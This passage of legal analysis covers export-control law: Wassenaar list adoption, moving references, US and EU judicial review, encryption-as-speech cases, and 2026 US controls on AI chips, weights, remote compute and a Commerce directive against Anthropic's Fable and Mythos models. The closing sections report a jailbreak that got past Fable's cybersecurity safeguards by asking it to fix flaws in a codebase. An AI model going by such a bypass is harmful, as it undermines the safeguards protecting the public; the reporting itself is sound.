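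That procedure made it hard to stop a single entry. Parliament and the Council could not amend the Commission's act, so they could block this entry only by rejecting the year's other changes too. The Commission had little reason to leave the entry out, since the member states had accepted it.

In Washington, BIS could remove one topic from the package and adopt the rest, and no statute set a deadline for adopting the topic it had removed. It could also ask for public comment, and the responses gave it a reason to wait.

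The content of the law mattered too. American deemed-export rules cover conversations between colleagues in the same building, while the EU defines exports by what leaves its territory, so a Berlin company could discuss an exploit with an Indian employee in its own office without exporting anything. The American proposal was also stricter than Wassenaar required, because BIS itself chose the near-worldwide licence requirement and the presumption of refusal.

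Finally, the companies with the most to lose were American. Microsoft's witness said that 81% of the world's security companies were based in the United States. Mulholland suggested that other members had seen no harm because they had little industry to harm. That is too dismissive of Europe and Japan, but it may partly explain the silence.

### How evenly members apply the lists

There is little comparative evidence, and most of it concerns adoption, not enforcement. Ganzer gave the clearest figure, testifying that 31 of Wassenaar's 41 members had implemented the intrusion entries by January 2016. Van Diepen took their experience as a sign that the control could work, since they had applied it for over a year "without apparent controversy".

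The figure is weaker support than it seems. Twenty-seven of the 41 members were then EU states, all bound by a single EU act. If the officials counted each of those states, only four of the other fourteen members had adopted the entries, and the United States was not among them. The figure also counts only laws, not licences, refusals or prosecutions.

Privacy International found that the lists also take effect unevenly because national laws refer to them in different ways. In 2013, South Africa's rules still cited the 2010 edition of Wassenaar's lists, so later additions had no effect there until the government changed the reference.

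Members that have adopted the same text can still apply it differently. Symantec's witness told Congress that implementation varied greatly from country to country, and that her company was holding back a product already released in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do. Microsoft's witness said that Italy had licensed Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the entry, to keep selling, and that leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. Her testimony shows that a government can adopt an entry and then license a company that its drafters had in mind, but she gave no dates for the sales, so it does not prove that they took place under the licence.

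A proper measure of uniformity would compare decisions on similar products and buyers across all members. Outsiders cannot easily do this because Wassenaar's members keep the licensing information they exchange confidential.

### What other members can do

If a member fails to adopt an entry, the others can ask it to explain, privately or at a meeting. They can offer help with drafting or agree to change the text, as they did in 2017. They cannot take the member to court or fine it. Expelling it would presumably require consensus, which would include the member's own consent.

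Members notify each other when they refuse a licence, but these denial notices do little when a government has never adopted an entry. That government requires no licences under the entry, so it has no refusals or approvals to report. The duty to report undercutting also did not cover the intrusion entries, because they were not on the more sensitive tiers.

The remaining reason to comply is reputation. Van Diepen told Congress that keeping American commitments was central to persuading other countries to keep theirs, in the nuclear, chemical, biological and missile groups as well as in Wassenaar. The concern was probably sincere, and it may have encouraged the administration to seek a new text instead of ignoring the old one, but it did not make BIS act quickly.

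A government can apply more pressure by using its own licensing law to make exports to the other country harder, as the United States has done with Russia. Few members could bear the consequences of trying this against the United States.

### What the delay cost and what it prevented

The intrusion case can be read as a plain failure of national discretion. The members had agreed that these tools needed control, but the United States, which had most of the industry, then went eight years without applying the entries. European companies had to seek licences under a control that their American competitors did not face. BIS already controlled many of the products for their encryption functions, which narrowed the gap somewhat, but those rules served another purpose and most encryption products qualified for an exception.

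Another argument for discretion is that it guards against bad drafting. Wassenaar's experts and 41 governments had accepted the text, and Commerce's advisers had not objected to the original idea. Companies identified the problem within two months of BIS asking them. If the entry had become American law as soon as Wassenaar agreed it, an engineer who sent exploit code to a foreign colleague to help repair a flaw could have committed an offence.

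The need to correct the text justifies much of the delay up to December 2017, but it does not explain the following years well, when the members had already corrected the wording and BIS still had no rule. BIS recounts the renegotiation in the preamble to its 2021 rule but does not explain the later delay.

The safeguard's effect also depended on which member used it. Any member could have declined to adopt the entry, but the United States was backed by the world's largest security industry when it asked the others to reopen the text. A smaller government with the same complaint might have protected its own companies but left the faulty wording in force everywhere else.

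## Automatic adoption and what courts allow

The United States could take eight years to implement the intrusion-software entries because a change to Wassenaar's list does not bind American exporters until BIS makes a rule. A legislature can avoid that wait by writing a law that refers to the outside list "as amended from time to time." When the group changes its list, the law changes too, without further domestic action. Lawyers call this dynamic incorporation by reference.

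### Israel's defence export law

Israel is outside Wassenaar, but its defence ministry began to follow the group's standards in 2006 and opened an export control division that year, after a serious rift with the United States over defence exports to China (Eilam, 2007, *Defense Export Control in 2007*). Israel then adopted a new statute, the *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007*, which is available in an unofficial English translation (Israeli Ministry of Defense, 2007).

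Israel's definition of controlled dual-use equipment covers items on Wassenaar's dual-use list, "as periodically updated", if the buyer intends them for a defence use. Its definition of combat equipment refers to Wassenaar's munitions list in the same way. Privacy International took this to mean that new entries apply in Israel immediately.

The text is less clear than that, because both definitions also cover other equipment "as shall be set forth in the Minister's order", and that phrase could apply to the other equipment alone or to the Wassenaar items too. The law defines defence know-how partly by reference to technology "included in the order", which suggests that the drafters expected a minister to issue orders in either case. The definition of missile equipment mentions the missile regime's updated annex and the minister's order together, and it has no "other" items to which the order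 could be limited. A new missile entry therefore probably needs a ministerial act.

The defence law also doesn't cover much of the trade. Israel's economy ministry generally licenses Wassenaar dual-use items for civilian buyers, as well as items on the Australia Group and Nuclear Suppliers Group dual-use lists, according to BIS's *Israel Export Control Information*. The law firm Shibolet reports in *Israel's Proposed New Dual-Use Export Control Law* (2026) that the ministry relies on orders from 2004 and 2006, and has assessed that most dual-use exports may be leaving without the required licences.

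In March 2026 the economy ministry published a draft law to replace those orders. The new list would start from the regimes' lists, but a minister could add items after consulting other departments. One reason for the change is that the regimes are slow to list emerging technologies. Automatic adoption covers only the items that the regimes have agreed to list.

### The American missile-sanctions law

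Congress used a moving reference in 1990, in the same legislation that told Commerce to list the missile regime's dual-use items. To punish people who trade in missile technology, Congress had to define that technology. The U.S. Code defines the "MTCR Annex" as the regime's guidelines and its equipment and technology annex, "and any amendments thereto". If the regime's members later add a type of engine part, the definition includes it without a vote in Congress or a rule from BIS.

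Sanctions aren't automatic, however. The President must first determine that someone knowingly made a prohibited trade. To be sanctioned, an American must also have broken existing export law, according to the fuller text reproduced by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. A foreign company can be sanctioned only if the item would fall under American jurisdiction if it came from the United States. The penalty for trading a less sensitive item includes a two-year loss of American government contracts for missile equipment.

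The United States can veto any amendment to the missile regime's annex, so its government has accepted every change that enters the definition. Israel has no vote at Wassenaar, so it cannot block changes there.

| Method | Example | What happens when the group changes its list |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by a new legal act | Commerce Control List; EU Annex I | Nothing, until BIS or the Commission acts |
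| Reference to a fixed edition | South Africa's rules in 2013 | Nothing, until the government updates the reference |
| Reference to the list as amended | US missile-sanctions definitions; Israel's defence export law, on one reading | The definition changes at once |

BIS could not simply adopt the third method in the EAR. The U.S. Code exempts BIS from ordinary rulemaking but not from section 552 of title 5, which requires agencies to publish their rules. Under that section, an agency can refer to an outside document only with the approval of the Federal Register's director, whose regulations limit the reference to the approved edition. Congress can refer to future editions because those regulations bind only agencies.

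A moving reference would prevent copying errors, such as the swapped digits in BIS's electronics entry. It would also have removed the pause during which software companies found the fault in the intrusion-software entries.

### Lists adopted by the Security Council

UN members promise in the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can impose duties that an informal group cannot. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but a government can comply with a list it has written itself. A footnote defines the materials to control as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national control lists. The resolution "calls upon" states to develop such lists where necessary, which is weaker than an order.

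The Council went further with North Korea in Resolution 1718, which it adopted unanimously on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. The resolution required every state to stop supplying North Korea with items listed in several UN documents. Some reproduced the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, and another, on chemical and biological items, drew on the Australia Group's work. Countries that had never had a vote in any of the groups had to apply the groups' lists to exports to North Korea. China voted for the resolution although it belonged to neither the missile regime nor the Australia Group.

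The Council referred to fixed editions of the regimes' lists, so later changes did not apply until the Council or its sanctions committee adopted them. In January 2013 the Council switched to newer nuclear and missile lists, and that March it told the committee to review the lists every year. In November 2016 the Council ordered another list, of dual-use items related to conventional arms, which the Wassenaar Arrangement covers.

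Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so going through the Council would not get around Russian objections. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the North Korea sanctions, though the sanctions themselves stayed in force.

Security Council resolutions bind governments, which still need domestic rules to bind their companies. Courts can review those rules. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU Court of Justice held that it could check an EU regulation against fundamental rights even though it carried out a Security Council resolution.

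### The American objection to outside lawmakers

The US Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to anyone else. Congress may let an agency work out details if it provides an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority. Automatic adoption of a Wassenaar list would face a stronger objection than delegation to an agency, because foreign officials whom American voters cannot remove help write the list. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that later decisions by the parties to the ozone treaty were not enforceable "law", partly because treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions.

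The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under the doctrine, both in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In 2019, four justices signalled interest in reviving the doctrine, but the Court declined to do so at the next major opportunity, by six votes to three.

That decision, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for groups such as poor and rural customers. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets each quarter. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the industry's expected revenue, and the rate follows from those figures. The challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had then passed some of it to the private company.

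Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, held that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC could use the company's figures because the agency kept the final decision. The challengers complained that the FCC almost always accepted those figures. Kagan answered that a private recommendation is acceptable if it takes effect only with the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

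Kagan compared two coal cases. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a revised system in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

BIS resembles the agency in the 1940 case because it can change, delay or leave out a Wassenaar entry. Under Kagan's reasoning, a court would probably uphold the rule even if BIS copied every entry word for word.

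The comparison isn't exact. The FCC appoints the private company's board and approves its budget, and the Court relied on that control as well as on the FCC's final say. BIS has no such authority over Wassenaar. But the American government can veto a Wassenaar entry before BIS sees a final text, which makes it hard to argue that foreigners are imposing rules on the United States.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh added, in an opinion no other justice joined, that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy because the President has his own constitutional powers in those areas. Lower courts have also been unreceptive to nondelegation challenges in export cases. In *United States v. Kuok* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a challenge to the Arms Export Control Act, which authorizes the separate list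 of weapons.

A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that the Court left the test alone because it had already limited agencies in other ways. It no longer defers to their readings of unclear statutes, and it now requires clear permission from Congress for rules of major economic or political importance. Exporters may get little help from that requirement because, as Kavanaugh noted, the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy.

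A law that automatically adopts future changes to an outside list is easier to challenge in court, because no agency has to approve each change. The missile-sanctions law is somewhat protected because it requires the President to make a determination and an American to have broken other export law. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether Congress can give legal force to an international group's future decisions.

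### Challenging a listing in an American court

An American laser maker might accept that BIS may keep a control list but object to its own product being on it, because foreign competitors sell the same thing freely. It would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act bars such suits over nearly everything except civil penalties, including those under the rules against joining foreign boycotts.

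The 1979 Act contained nearly identical wording. It was the only major export control statute with such an exemption, according to a 1991 National Academies study. Most of the leading cases date from that period.

In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Mandel* (1990), two defendants charged with exporting listed items asked for the Commerce Department records behind the listing. The district court ordered the government to hand them over, but the appeals court reversed because the records could not help the defence. It held that the Secretary's reasons for listing an item are not part of the crime prosecutors must prove. It also found no usable legal standard for judges to decide whether an export would add significantly to another country's military strength.

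Two years later, in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit considered whether Congress could exclude judicial review at all. Ognian Bozarov, a Bulgarian trade official, had negotiated to buy computer-disc manufacturing equipment from a Dutch company, which obtained it from an American supplier. Prosecutors indicted him in 1983, and officers arrested him when he flew to San Francisco in 1990. He said his partners had told him the equipment needed no licence.

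The district judge dismissed the indictment, relying partly on a 1991 opinion by Justice Thurgood Marshall in a case about banned drugs. Marshall had argued that when breaking an agency's rules is a crime, a defendant must be able to ask a court whether the agency stayed within the limits set by Congress.

The appeals court disagreed and restored the charge. It held that the purpose of an intelligible principle is to guide the executive and let Congress check whether officials have obeyed it, so courts don't always need to be able to apply it. It pointed out that Marshall had not written for the majority. It also reasoned that Congress had created the crime by forbidding unlicensed exports, while the Secretary only decided which goods needed a licence.

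Under *Bozarov*, an exporter can still raise a constitutional claim that has some plausible basis, or argue that the Secretary acted completely outside the powers Congress granted. A company could probably get a hearing if BIS listed its product to punish the company's political views, but it could not get one by arguing that BIS overestimated the military value of its laser.

*Mandel* and *Bozarov* remain precedents in the Ninth Circuit, but courts elsewhere do not have to follow them. Although Congress has since repealed the 1979 Act, their reasoning should still apply because the 2018 Act repeats the bar on review almost word for word. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that courts could review another kind of decision, orders denying someone export privileges, despite statutory language to the contrary, as Mehnert (1988) reported in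 *Court Finds Jurisdiction Over Department of Commerce Reversal of Export Control Denial*.

An exporter may also accept the list entry but deny that it covers the product. *United States v. Spawr Optical Research, Inc.* (1988) concerned a company that had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union. The Ninth Circuit's majority treated the Secretary's determination that the goods were on the list as conclusive at a criminal trial. Judge Pregerson, dissenting, agreed that courts could not review the decision to list a commodity, but thought the jury should decide whether the list covered the goods.

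Later cases favour his view. In 1995 the Supreme Court held, in *United States v. Gaudin*, that juries must decide every element of a crime. In 2009 the appeals court in Chicago heard *United States v. Pulungan*, a case about rifle scopes under the arms export law. The court warned of serious constitutional problems if officials could classify an item without giving reasons or letting a jury examine the question.

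Moloney (2025) worries that the Supreme Court's recent limits on agencies will weaken BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds foreign companies to the Entity List of buyers subject to special licence requirements. The ruling that ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes may matter less than Moloney fears, because the Court based it on the review chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to most BIS decisions. Moloney also acknowledges that the listings often lack transparency and that courts can review them only in limited ways.

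### Encryption code as speech

Exporters' free-speech claims under the First Amendment were among the few constitutional claims that made progress in court. In the 1990s an American needed a licence to post most strong encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Control List in 1996, and specified in his order that it created no right to judicial review.

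Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, including its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadline for a final decision. They also offered no prompt review by a court, so the exemption from judicial review that had helped the government in *Mandel* counted against it in this case.

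That September the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. Lawyers still cite the panel's reasoning, but courts don't have to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing source code, but required a licence for the same material in electronic form. The district court ruled against him because it considered source code mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange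 ideas.

In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit accepted that the government can regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict speech much more than necessary. It sent the case back so the district court could consider the new encryption rules. Its holding on source code remains binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The current EAR leave most published encryption source code uncontrolled, so the courts have had little reason to return to the question.

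### Limits on the Commission in EU courts

Unlike American law, EU law does not bar judicial review. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU Court of Justice reviews the legality of Commission acts other than recommendations and opinions. A company can ask the EU's General Court, which hears companies' cases first, to annul the delegated act that copied a Wassenaar entry into Annex I, but not the Wassenaar entry itself.

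Governments, Parliament and the Council can bring such a case without showing that the act affects them. A company has to show that the act directly changes its legal position. It must also show that the act either singles it out or is a general, non-legislative measure that needs no implementing measures. An exporter could argue that Annex I fits this last description because the licence requirement applies by itself. The Commission might reply that the national licensing decision is an implementing measure.

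The treaty also allows only two months to bring a challenge, which procedural rules extend by a few weeks for acts published in the Official Journal. The period for challenging the November 2025 update ended in February 2026, and the period for the November 2026 update runs until February 2027.

After that, a company can challenge a licence refusal in a national court and argue that the underlying entry is invalid. The national court cannot annul EU law, so it must refer the question to the Court of Justice if it has serious doubts. A company that clearly could have sued in time under Article 263 may be barred from making this argument.

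One ground for annulment is that the Commission has decided something "essential", which Parliament and the Council may not delegate. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice described essential elements as those that require political choices between conflicting interests. It added that some powers interfere so seriously with fundamental rights that the legislature must be involved.

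Companies have won cases of this kind. Dyson challenged a delegated regulation under which laboratories tested vacuum cleaners' energy use with empty dust containers. In 2018 the General Court annulled the regulation because the underlying law required energy labels to reflect actual use, and the Commission had departed from that essential element. In 2022 the same court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen, finding that the Commission had made a manifest error in accepting a key scientific study. An American court would be very unlikely to examine the evidence behind a BIS listing in that way.

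For Annex I, the essential choices appear in the regulation, which sets out when exporters need a licence and what authorities should consider. A new volume limit for chemical tanks is plainly a technical detail, but controlling a whole new industry looks more like a political choice between trade and security. The Commission can answer that Parliament and the Council made that choice when they tied Annex I to the regimes' commitments. This answer depends on the commitments being real limits, so the dispute over the 500 series could also matter here.

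EU legislation may also refer to an outside text without copying it, but whom the text can bind depends on whether it has been officially published. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld a directive under which cigarette makers measure emissions by standards from the International Organization for Standardization, a private body that sells its documents. The standards could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them in the Official Journal, but they could bind the manufacturers, who had access to them. Wassenaar publishes its lists for free, so access would be less of a problem, but an EU rule that only pointed to its website would still raise the question of official publication.

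### How wine recommendations gained legal effects

The Court of Justice considered the legal effect of a non-binding text most directly in a case about wine. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), a treaty body, recommends winemaking practices and methods of testing wine. Its recommendations are not binding under international law. At the time, 21 EU member states belonged to the OIV, but the EU itself did not.

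EU farm legislation nevertheless gave the OIV's recommendations considerable force. The Commission had to "base itself" on them when authorising winemaking practices. The legislation went further for wine testing and required the methods "recommended and published by the OIV", which amounts to a moving reference like the one in Israel's defence law.

In June 2012 the Council decided by qualified majority how those 21 states should vote on the OIV's next recommendations. Germany, which had voted against the decision, asked the court to annul it, with support from seven other governments. The treaty lets the Council set a common EU position in "a body set up by an agreement" when that body is about to adopt "acts having legal effects". Germany argued that this power applied only if the EU belonged to the body and the acts were binding in international law. The Advocate General, who advises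 the court, agreed on both conditions, but the judges rejected them (Peers, 2014).

In *Germany v Council* (2014), the EU Court of Justice found that the recommendations could decisively influence the content of EU law. Although the organisation that wrote them could not bind anyone, they had legal effects "in particular by reason of their incorporation into EU law". The Council could therefore tell the member states how to vote.

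Such a decision limits what a government may do at the international meeting. Germany later voted against a Council position at a meeting of the international rail organisation and publicly opposed it. The Commission sued, and in *Commission v Germany* (2019) the EU Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken its obligations.

The wine judgment supports the view that Wassenaar's lists have legal effects in the EU, because Article 17(1) ties Annex I to them. It doesn't establish that every such link is valid, since Germany challenged the voting decision and not the wine legislation. It is also unclear whether the judgment lets the Council decide how member states vote at Wassenaar. A treaty set up the OIV, but governments created Wassenaar through a political understanding, which may not count as "an agreement" under the EU treaty article.

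## What export law has ordered AI developers to do

Governments have already applied export law to AI software, chips, rented computing power and, for 18 days in June 2026, two finished AI models. Few of these controls came from an export-control regime. Wassenaar's entry on fast computers covers some of the servers that AI companies use, and its intrusion-software entries can cover a hacking tool that contains AI. National governments, especially the US government, wrote most of the other rules without waiting for an agreed list.

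### Software, chips and model weights

In January 2020 BIS listed one narrow kind of AI software, for training a type of neural network to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. The entry covered only programs that let a user mark examples of an object, such as a house or a vehicle, on screen. The program then had to even out differences in scale, colour and rotation, train the network on the examples and find the object in new images. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

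BIS put this control in its temporary 0Y521 series and renewed it in 2021 and 2022 while it sought agreement from other governments. BIS seems to have let the control lapse when the second renewal ended in January 2023, which would have made the software EAR99. Even while in force, the entry covered only programs that trained one type of network.

Export controls on chips have mattered far more. The American controls date from a rule that BIS released on 7 October 2022 and revised a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The main chip entry is 3A090. The United States imposed this control on its own, although the first 0 in an entry's number normally indicates a Wassenaar item.

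Like the entry for reaction vessels, this entry relies on measurable parameters. The main parameter is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of the entry. Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, scores about 15,800. The 2022 version of the entry covered only chips that also had a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia made chips with slower connections for China. BIS dropped that condition in 2023.

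BIS can relax or tighten these controls without changing the parameters. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send certain chips, including the H200, to China and Macau. If the exporter meets strict conditions, BIS now decides case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the conditions include certification that the United States has enough supply, testing by an American third party and safeguards against remote use by others. In May BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023.

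The 2022 rule also requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they supply nothing the EAR would otherwise cover.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS extended the list to the models themselves when its AI Diffusion Rule added an entry, 4E091, for model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need nearly ten months to do that many operations.

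The threshold was a proxy for a model's capability, much as corrosion resistance is a proxy for use in nerve-agent production. A developer could estimate the number of operations before training began, but that number measured only the computation used to train a model. A more efficient developer could reach the same capability with less computation.

Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to apply it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it.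 BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, having never enforced it.

### Remote use of computing power

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one abroad and use it over the internet. For years BIS did not treat this as an export. It concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company train a model on chips that needed a licence to be shipped to China.

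The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that also ended the Diffusion Rule, narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200 chips.

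The licence requirement still applies to the chips, not to the rental. If a data centre abroad takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence because BIS treats this as a new transfer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

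The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS took none of this from a regime's list. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule took effect on publication, and companies can comment for 60 days afterwards.

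### The directive to Anthropic

The best-known order applied to finished models. Anthropic, an American AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

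At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The letter covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product or transaction. BIS does not have to publish the letter or seek comments. It had sent such letters to Nvidia about chip exports to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

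Commerce cited two legal grounds in the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the power under section 1758 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce did not use the entry for model weights, which was still in the regulations.

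Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that night, including Americans, whom Commerce had not ordered it to cut off. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon was a credible but awkward source because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that account, the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix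 the flaw or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

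Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable had in the Amazon report.

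The two sides therefore agreed that the jailbreak existed but disagreed about whether it gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic's evidence on this is fairly specific, though it comes from the company under investigation. The government published no tests of its own. At a House hearing in July, Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from the center tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

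### How the controls ended

Commerce eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable stayed under the original order (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

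By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's letter recorded commitments to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

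Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Ten days before the June directive, the President issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review system for new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

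### Was it lawful?

Lawyers generally accepted that BIS could send a company an "is informed" letter, but they doubted that it could send this one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the order unprecedented, because BIS normally limits such letters to particular buyers or uses.

The letter's breadth was hardest to reconcile with section 744.22, which deals with military intelligence in a limited set of countries. The letter covered every foreign person, including Canadian lawyers and Danish nurses. Commerce could argue that it had no other way to keep the models from Russian or Chinese intelligence, because their officers do not sign up under their own names. But that argument would turn a rule about a few countries into a worldwide ban on almost anything spies might want to use.

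Commerce's other legal ground, section 1758, fits the facts better. It expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control, but that power covers technologies that the government has identified through the section's interagency process. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process before acting (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that such letters did not need one. That may be correct for an ordinary letter about diversion, but it is a weaker answer for one that relies on section 1758.

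Lawyers also disputed whether Anthropic had exported anything. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who can reach them on the company's servers. The answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use some other controlled item, such as a hacking tool, but the letter did not identify such an item and restricted the models as a whole. Access to the running model fits the regulations least well.

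Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing by itself. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also told companies for years that letting foreigners use hosted software was not an export.

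Commerce's best reply is distillation, but that risk does not seem to make an ordinary chat with a model a deemed export. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though it carries a similar risk, since a skilled engineer can work back from it towards the source code.

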